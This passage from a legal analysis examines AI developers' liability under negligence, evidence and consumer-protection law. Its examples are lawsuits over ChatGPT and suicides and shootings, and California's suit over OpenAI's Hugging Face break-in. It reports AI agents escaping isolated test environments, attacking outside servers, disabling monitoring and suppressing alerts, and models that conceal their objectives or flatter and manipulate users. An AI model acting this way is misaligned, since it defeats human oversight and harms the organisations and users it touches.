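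*Dillenbeck* and *Wright* conflict less than they seem to. In *Wright*, Wal-Mart never disputed that the jury could see the manual, and both courts left it to the jury to decide what reasonable care required. They differ over what jurors may infer from the rule. In California, a plaintiff can present it as a sign of what care requires, and the company has to persuade the jury otherwise. In Indiana, a judge may not tell jurors that the rule shows what the company thought ordinary care was. New York's highest court went further in a 1992 decision that Boehm cites, holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

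Boehm added that "this door swings both ways": a company's belief that it acted reasonably is no defence if it did not. So the reasoning that protects a developer with an ambitious framework also means that a developer can't defend itself by setting an easy standard and meeting it.

The second ground for *Dillenbeck* is that an employee who disobeys an employer's safety rule may be careless whatever the rule requires. This reasoning fits a researcher who skips a mandatory test better than it fits leaders who overrule their safety staff, because leaders can usually change the rule. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, would not break its framework by rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A plaintiff would have to challenge the decision itself, and would want to know what reasons the leaders gave at the time.

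### Taking on a task and doing it badly

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge under tow ran aground, allegedly because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had failed. The US Supreme Court held that the government had no duty to provide a lighthouse, but once it ran one and sailors relied on its light, the government had to take due care to keep the light working.

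The Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out this rule in two sections. Section 323 covers anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect someone else. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the other person came to harm by relying on the service. Section 324A extends this to third parties, such as factory workers injured after an insurer inspects the factory carelessly. Under Section 324A, a careless defendant is also liable if it had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.

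A safety framework looks rather like an undertaking of this kind, since the developer announces that it will test for dangers and guard against them. But a developer can reply that it tests its own product for its own purposes and isn't providing a service to anyone. Section 323 also expressly leaves open whether it covers a defendant who promised a service but never began it. A plaintiff has a stronger case against a developer that began a service, such as monitoring conversations for signs of danger, and performed it badly.

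Reliance is harder to prove. A teenager who confides in a chatbot has almost certainly not read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. A business customer could more plausibly have relied on the developer's safety documents. Suppose a hospital skips its own tests of a model because its staff read in a system card that the developer had tested it for dangerous medical advice, and then gives the model to patients. An injured patient could argue under section 324A that the hospital had relied on the developer. The patient would need evidence of what the hospital's staff read and what they would have done otherwise.

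The alternative is to show that the carelessness increased the risk. Many courts judge this by comparing the careless service with no service at all. By that test, a thin evaluation leaves people no worse off than no evaluation, unless the developer would have held back the release without the evaluation.

A plaintiff doesn't need the undertaking rule for most injuries that a model causes directly, because the developer already owes a duty of care for the risks its own product creates. The rule could matter more when another person caused the harm and the developer says it had no duty to step in.

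### Knowing about the danger

Negligence covers only risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A written risk finding can make it easy for the plaintiff to prove that the risk was foreseeable. It can also support punitive damages if the company knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it.

The standard example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A stalled Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions at around 20 miles per hour, and its engineers had identified cheap ways to protect it. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award, citing evidence that Ford's managers knew the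 test results and put off the changes to save money.

A risk assessment for an AI model will often be less damning than the evidence against Ford. Ford knew how the tank would fail and how to fix it, whereas an AI developer may know only that a model misbehaves in a small share of simulated cases, and may have no reliable fix. A company can also foresee a risk without being careless about it, just as every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash. A developer that found a danger, added a safeguard and tested the safeguard can use the same assessment to show that it responded.

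A finding also proves only that the company knew of the risk it describes. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra could break into hardened systems would help a cyberattack victim's suit, but not one by a family whose child came to believe delusions from a chatbot. The most useful documents for that family would likely be internal emails, mental-health evaluations and complaints from users.

Knowledge can also raise the standard of care. Tobriner held that if Weber knew what the bulletins taught about sirens and blind corners, the jury should compare him with a reasonably careful person who knew the same things. If he didn't know, the jury could hold his ignorance against him, because the police chief had said the bulletins contained what an officer should know. By the same logic, an executive who approves a release can't gain much by not reading the risk assessment.

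### What the chatbot suits allege about testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file lists negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn among the claims.

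The Raines' account of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used, is central to their negligence claim. They allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, and that this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week". They also allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Their lawyers told Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, that they would prove OpenAI rushed the chatbot out for money.

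OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025 and quoted by Ramakrishnan, it describes "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". It adds that GPT-4o passed, as OpenAI's published safety scorecard shows. To prove it took care, OpenAI is therefore relying on the same pre-release assessment that the Raines are attacking as proof of haste.

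If the Raines can show that OpenAI's staff had planned months of testing, *Dillenbeck* should help them put that plan before the jury. It would be good evidence of how much testing people at OpenAI thought adequate before the launch date moved. OpenAI could answer that the plan was overcautious, or that the shorter programme tested for the same things. The Raines would also have to prove that the extra weeks of testing would probably have exposed the behaviour that harmed their son and led OpenAI to change it.

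The scorecard's tests may also have measured the wrong thing. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model could pass a test made up of short exchanges and still respond unsafely to a vulnerable person who talks to it for months. The jury would need to know how long the test conversations were, not just whether the model passed.

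Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat a system's safety architecture, meaning the safeguards actually built into it, as evidence of whether the people responsible met the standard of care. That would make it harder for a company to win by pointing to its paperwork. Expert witnesses would still have to tell the jury what a careful developer would have built.

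Many other suits follow the same pattern, including seven filed in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter and agree) and psychologically manipulative. Those warnings, if they existed, would be direct evidence that OpenAI knew of these risks.

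Ramakrishnan notes that a December 2025 suit also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint Deployment Safety Board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". A company sets up such a board partly to show that it takes care. If the board knew about a serious gap in the testing when it approved a release, its minutes could become some of the plaintiff's best evidence.

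No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts similar suits before one judge but doesn't settle who is right. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

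In a separate federal case about two deaths, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit. His decision depended on whether the state proceedings would resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), and not on the quality of OpenAI's testing.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company after her son died by suicide, following what she described as a harmful dependency on a role-playing chatbot. In 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected, at that early stage, the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, explains that the negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and released it anyway.

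At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Because the case settled, no jury decided what the developers knew. *Garcia* therefore helps plaintiffs who can allege knowledge in some detail, but it does not establish how strong the proof has to be.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how much weight an AI developer's safety framework should carry for or against the developer.

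### Two shootings and a threshold for calling the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Months earlier OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to lawsuits reported by Michigan Public (2026). Staff debated whether to warn the police. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI's leaders decided against warning them and deactivated the account, and that the shooter then made a new one.

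Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco in April, alleging negligence and a dangerously defective product. Surviving teachers and students filed 30 more around the start of September, accusing OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". OpenAI has said the shooter's account didn't meet its threshold for alerting the police, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

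That threshold is an internal safety rule, and on OpenAI's account the company followed it. Under the reasoning in *Wright*, following the rule doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI chose the threshold, and a jury could decide that a reasonably careful company would have set it lower, or that these conversations met it. The plaintiffs can also cite the internal debate to show that employees saw a real danger, though OpenAI can cite it to show that the company took the question seriously.

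Before a jury considers any of this, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed them a duty. American courts don't usually require one person to protect strangers from another, with some exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The plaintiffs could argue that a company that reads a user's violent plans is in a similar position. OpenAI could reply that it has hundreds of millions of users, has no professional relationship with them, and has much less basis than a therapist for judging which of them mean what they write.

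The argument from the undertaking rule is weaker. OpenAI set up a system to find violent users and arguably ran it badly in this case. But there is no sign that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on that system, and closing the account doesn't seem to have made the shooting more likely than leaving it open would have.

Causation is uncertain too. The plaintiffs would have to show that a warning would probably have led the police to act in a way that prevented an attack months later.

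OpenAI's position is easier in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it "could not have known" what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the company's own monitoring had flagged the account.

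### Does liability reward ignorance?

The comparison between the two shootings suggests an unpleasant strategy, which is to avoid looking for violent users. If OpenAI had never looked, it could have said in both cases that it knew nothing.

Ramakrishnan considers this a general weakness of tort law. A company that investigates its product can use the record as proof of care, but plaintiffs can use the same record as evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. The company may therefore prefer not to run a test or follow up a worrying result. Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid bad findings, which hurt sales, and the threat of lawsuits gives them another.

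Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. AI developers have faced far fewer requirements to report hazards than carmakers and chemical companies, though laws such as SB 53 have begun to change this. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks. Scientists still poorly understand some of the worst risks, including a model evading human control.

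Under strict liability, a company can be liable whether or not it knew about a danger, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem. Proof that the company knew would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that a product can cause harm would also become more damaging to the company, because causation is most of what the plaintiff has to prove under strict liability.

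If a developer keeps a model that could help with cyberattacks on its own servers, its logs may be evidence of which model an attacker used. Victims will struggle to trace an attack back to the model if anyone can download it, so a developer that wants to avoid proof of causation has a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this against the chance that a jury finds the open release careless. Strict liability lacks that deterrent because it doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless.

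Deliberate ignorance is itself careless, because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by a worker who had breathed asbestos for decades, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they must test their products. A developer that skips a test because it fears the result has arguably already breached its duty. If that reason comes out, the jury may also award punitive damages.

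This reply is right about the law but understates how hard the case is to prove. A plaintiff has to discover that the company considered the test and dropped it, and then prove what the test would have found. Ford's crash tests showed the jury exactly what was wrong with the Pinto. If a company never ran such tests, the plaintiff's experts would have to work out what they would have shown, and some plaintiffs would give up or settle cheaply. Companies therefore still have an incentive not to test, though it is weaker than it first appears.

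It's hard to tell how much the threat of liability deters AI companies from testing for risks and publishing what they find. It did not stop OpenAI from reporting in September 2026 that Astra could evade monitoring, even though the company was already fighting dozens of lawsuits. But outsiders can't see which findings OpenAI left out or which tests it chose not to run.

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would increase liability for staying ignorant of risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not having hired such outsiders. These measures would apply only after someone had been hurt, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they would fully offset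 the incentives to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan calls for regulation that requires developers to investigate risks beforehand and lets independent people check that they do.

### What a company can keep from the jury

The law of evidence already gives companies some protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. Otherwise a company might hesitate to fix a danger for fear of seeming to admit fault. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police after Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs generally couldn't use the change to prove that the old threshold was careless. They might be able to use it for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that a lower threshold was impractical.

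This protection has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only changes made after the plaintiff's injury, so an earlier fix can be used against the company, even if it came after somebody else was hurt. Many courts also admit the investigation that led to a fix, even when they exclude the fix itself. California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT cases are pending, don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it covers only negligence and other culpable conduct. No version of the rule covers a pre-release risk assessment, because the assessment comes before the harm.

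Companies may try to keep a review confidential by conducting it through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents that a party prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, and few courts recognise a general privilege for candid self-criticism.

This approach failed for Capital One after a hacker stole data on about 100 million of its customers and applicants in 2019. The bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it gave the report to around 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers suing it, because Mandiant would have written something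 very similar even if nobody had threatened to sue.

After a data breach, Target ran two investigations, an ordinary one into what had happened and a separate one to help its lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the documents from the second. An AI developer could also run two separate investigations after a serious incident.

A company would have much more trouble keeping its routine pre-release assessments privileged. OpenAI's framework calls for its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Having a lawyer commission those reports wouldn't change why the company needs them. Claiming privilege is also awkward for a developer that wants credit for its testing, because courts generally don't let a party show the jury the favourable parts of an investigation and withhold the rest. OpenAI has already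 told the court in *Raine* that GPT-4o passed its tests, and the family's lawyers will want to see the results.

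## Can published safety promises be enforced as statements to the public?

Governments can enforce some published safety promises under consumer-protection law, which forbids businesses from misleading the public. They can bring such a case even if a developer's careless testing hurt nobody. These cases work best against specific claims about what the developer already does, and worst against general commitments to safety. California brought one against OpenAI in November 2026, and no judge appears to have ruled on it yet.

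### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled.

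California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice needs to meet only one of those descriptions to break the law. A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if nobody lied deliberately. Under "unlawful", a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law, perhaps including SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. A practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody and breaks no other law.

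A safety framework might count as commercial speech even if it isn't an advertisement. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike under the UCL over press releases and letters to newspapers and universities in which it replied to critics of working conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court rejected Nike's argument that the replies weren't commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding whether the replies were commercial speech, and the parties settled.

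By that reasoning, a system card that reports how a company tested its own product is probably commercial speech. An essay by the chief executive on whether AI might escape human control would have a much better claim to full protection.

### Facts, praise and promises

Courts dismiss vague praise as "puffery", on the theory that reasonable people don't rely on it. A developer's statement that safety is at the heart of everything it does would almost certainly be puffery. But if the developer wrote that staff monitored every test run around the clock, a record of one unmonitored run would prove it wrong. "Robust monitoring" falls between these examples. It can mean many things, but a company with no working monitoring would struggle to defend the phrase as opinion.

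Two investor suits show how judges have distinguished aspirations from statements that a company may have to answer for in court. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, who had publicly promoted the company's ethics code, resigned in 2010 over breaches of it. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not claim that everyone obeyed it. The other suit was against Massey Energy, a coal company, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that it had published misleadingly low accident rates while assuring everyone of its commitment to safety, and a federal judge in West Virginia let the case go ahead in 2012. A safety framework read by itself looks more like the ethics code, while the test scores in a system card look more like the accident rates.

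Promises about the future are harder to attack, because no one can check them when the company makes them. In traditional fraud law, the plaintiff has to prove that the company never intended to keep its promise. A broken promise isn't enough, since people honestly change their plans. Anthropic has written in its Transparency Hub that when models reach certain capability thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards", and that the policy "is designed to evolve". A plaintiff would find it hard to show that either statement was false on the day Anthropic published it. But Anthropic also writes in *Voluntary commitments* that it has "identified capability and usage thresholds" that map to required safeguards, and anyone can check that claim against the policy.

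A published promise can become a false statement about a company's current practice if the company leaves it up after abandoning it. The FTC has relied on this idea in privacy cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent its customers' personal information to other companies, then did so, and later rewrote its policy to permit it. In 2004 the FTC charged the company with deception for breaking the promise, and with unfairness for applying the new policy to people who had provided their information under the old one.

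A developer that had secretly decided to ignore its published pause rule would be in much the same position as Gateway before it rewrote its privacy policy. If the developer announced the change first, the deception claim would mostly disappear. The unfairness claim would be weaker too, because its customers haven't given it anything comparable to personal data in exchange for its safety policy.

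The FTC is now looking at AI companies' safety claims. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed on 15 October 2026 that the agency wanted information about possible consumer-protection violations. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the demands run to about 50 pages for each company. They cover marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards, which would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

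The FTC has limited powers over a first offence. It generally can't impose fines for breaking section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the US Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds through the courts. A case usually ends in an order that binds the company for years. The company can be fined if it breaks that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating an earlier privacy order. If an order required a developer to live up to its safety claims, the developer could therefore be fined for breaking promises it had made voluntarily.

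### California's case against OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

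Bonta sues under the UCL and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as health and safety. Florida's attorney general has combined similar claims in a suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users and also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

According to Bonta, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. He says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during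 testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to.

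### Misleading words and dangerous tests

Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered" the public, and either accusation could succeed without the other. California could still argue that the tests were a danger to the public if OpenAI had never said anything about its monitoring. Even if the agents had never escaped, the state could argue that OpenAI had described monitoring it didn't have.

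To win a claim based on OpenAI's statements, California has to compare particular statements with OpenAI's practice when it made them. Bonta writes that OpenAI promised "strict control" and "constant oversight" of its experimental tests. A gap of several days in oversight would contradict a promise of constant oversight, if OpenAI really made one, but might prove very little if the company said only that it took monitoring seriously.

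Breaking an internal policy doesn't deceive people who have never heard of it. To use the broken policies in this part of the case, California would have to show that OpenAI told the public it followed them, or that they covered something OpenAI had publicly promised, such as monitoring. The breaches are more useful as evidence that the testing was careless, for the reasons California's Supreme Court gave in *Dillenbeck*.

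How damaging the 80 losses of control are to OpenAI depends on details that aren't public. OpenAI may have run a huge number of tests, and most of the incidents may have been minor ones that its monitoring caught within minutes. If so, they would partly support its claim that it was watching. They would hurt OpenAI far more if outsiders had discovered them, or if the company had kept repeating its assurances as the incidents accumulated.

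OpenAI could also argue that the statements weren't material, because people choosing a chatbot don't care how the company isolates its experiments. That argument is stronger when the customer wants help with homework than when the customer is a bank deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its computers. Conditions in Nike's factories didn't hurt its customers either, but Kasky's case could still go forward.

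The nuisance claim depends on what OpenAI did. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This disclosure makes it harder to call OpenAI's statements deceptive, at least from October on, but easier to prove that the company knew it was taking a risk.

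California has won a large nuisance case on comparable reasoning. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay towards removing the paint. The court based their liability on that promotion, and merely making and selling paint would not have been enough. OpenAI is not accused of promoting break-ins, so California will have to persuade the judge that running the tests was itself a sufficiently direct cause of the danger. That seems easier than it was for paint, because OpenAI's own systems carried out the attack.

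Whether the danger was public in the legal sense is a harder question. OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed only Hugging Face and a few other organisations, which can each bring their own claims. Bonta answers that the incidents continue. In the complaint, he cites later intrusions into code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records, and argues that anything connected to the internet could be next.

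Pusateri's point that every lab has this problem is unlikely to defeat the nuisance claim, for the same reason that the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* couldn't rely on what other owners did. The point may help a little on deception, because reasonable people would have been less likely to take OpenAI's assurances at face value if everyone knew that no lab could fully control its agents.

### What California could win

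The state wants civil penalties, an injunction, an order to abate (remove) the danger, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices. UCL penalties go up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the judge counts a great many violations. In deception cases, judges can count every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for how it marketed pelvic mesh implants, after a count of well over 100,000 brochures and other materials.

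An injunction that covered only OpenAI's statements might not make anyone safer, because OpenAI could comply by saying less about its monitoring instead of improving it. To make OpenAI change how it runs tests, California needs to win its claims about the company's conduct. The judge would then have to decide what counts as adequate containment in a field where the methods change every few months.

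Bonta may have a firmer promise to enforce. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by POLITICO, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 when Bonta cleared its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state could enforce such an agreement without showing that anyone was likely to be misled. But the complaint's caption lists only the UCL and the nuisance statute.

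### A suit that takes the warnings as true

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a UCL suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want an injunction to halt the development of more powerful frontier models and are not asking for money. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs base much of their argument on what the companies and their leaders have said.

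They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They comment that the defendants "are not wrong" in these statements.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of overstating to the public how safe its testing was. The nonprofits' complaint is instead that five companies warned truthfully of a danger and created it anyway. Because the nonprofits agree with those warnings, they can't easily call them deceptive. The warnings mainly help them argue that the companies' conduct is unfair or unlawful.

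California courts haven't settled on one test for unfairness in consumer cases. Under a common version, the judge weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. The nonprofits can cite the companies' own estimates as evidence of harm. The companies will cite medical research, economic growth and defence against cyberattacks as evidence of usefulness. A chief executive's 25% isn't an estimate of what one company's next model will do, and the companies can say that their leaders' numbers were guesses about a whole technology, including what rivals and foreign governments might do with it.

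The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Kasky could sue Nike without having lost anything, but in 2004 California voters passed a measure that limits private UCL suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. An attorney general doesn't need to meet that condition, and nonprofits can sometimes meet it by showing that they spent resources on the problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' association had lost something of value when its staff spent time helping members respond to an insurer's policy. The time has to serve a mission the group already had, and work on the lawsuit doesn't count.

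The plaintiff's loss must result from each defendant's own practice. A group that has helped parents deal with chatbots might pass this test against the chatbots' maker, but it would find it harder to show that it spent money because of Meta's unreleased models. The incidents described at the start of the complaint all involve agents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The remedy may be the biggest obstacle. A judge who ordered a halt would have to specify which models it covered and what evidence would end it. Stopping five companies would also leave every other developer free to continue, so the defendants could argue that the order wouldn't prevent the harm. California judges can decline to decide a UCL claim that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and this one seems as clear an example as any. The suit's best chance may be a narrower order than the one requested, such as a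 ban on particular kinds of test until the companies can contain them.

### Why customers seldom sue over safety claims

Only the FTC can enforce section 5. Customers can sue under the UCL, and its requirement of lost money is less of a barrier for them. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let people sue over locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label because they said they wouldn't have bought the locks without it. A subscriber who paid for ChatGPT because of OpenAI's safety claims could make the same argument.

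The subscriber would also need to have relied on those claims, and hardly anyone reads a safety framework before buying a chatbot subscription. The court has relaxed this rule for long advertising campaigns, such as the tobacco industry's, where a smoker need not identify the exact advertisement they relied on. Safety claims in interviews and product announcements might eventually amount to such a campaign. Even then, the customer could recover only some or all of what they had paid, because the UCL doesn't provide damages for injuries. Someone hurt by a model would sue for negligence or product liability instead. In practice, enforcing most safety promises under deception law therefore falls to government lawyers, who choose which ones to pursue.

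### What Anthropic told investors

Share buyers get stronger protection than subscribers. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, they don't have to prove carelessness, and they usually don't have to prove that they read the registration statement. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned stock market listing, so it has had to describe its safety work under those rules.

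On the cover pages, Anthropic describes its legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The public can't enforce this duty to balance, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it. Even those shareholders would find it hard to challenge directors who made an informed and disinterested decision.

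About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing are risk factors, the section where companies list what could go wrong. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Anthropic admits that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

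Some of the disclosures describe past events. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and one took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic told those affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. Anthropic also expects that people may sue it for negligence, product liability, failure to warn and breaches of consumer-protection law.

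Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit (uncapped indemnities), and its insurance didn't pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Ordinary businesses face a similar gap, as state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to press reports cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A person injured in a catastrophe might therefore win a judgment but not be paid in full.

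### Does candour protect the company?

Warnings like these reduce Anthropic's exposure to investor lawsuits. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a forecast isn't misleading if the company accompanied it with specific warnings. An investor who lost money when a regulator halted a model release could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. A federal statute also protects forecasts, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the court-made doctrine.

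A warning can mislead if it describes a past event as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its general warnings about privacy and security risks hadn't materially changed, when it allegedly knew that a software flaw had already exposed users' data. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue. Anthropic took the safer course by reporting the four incidents as facts. If it had written only that its models might one day reach outside systems, it would have had the same problem as Alphabet.

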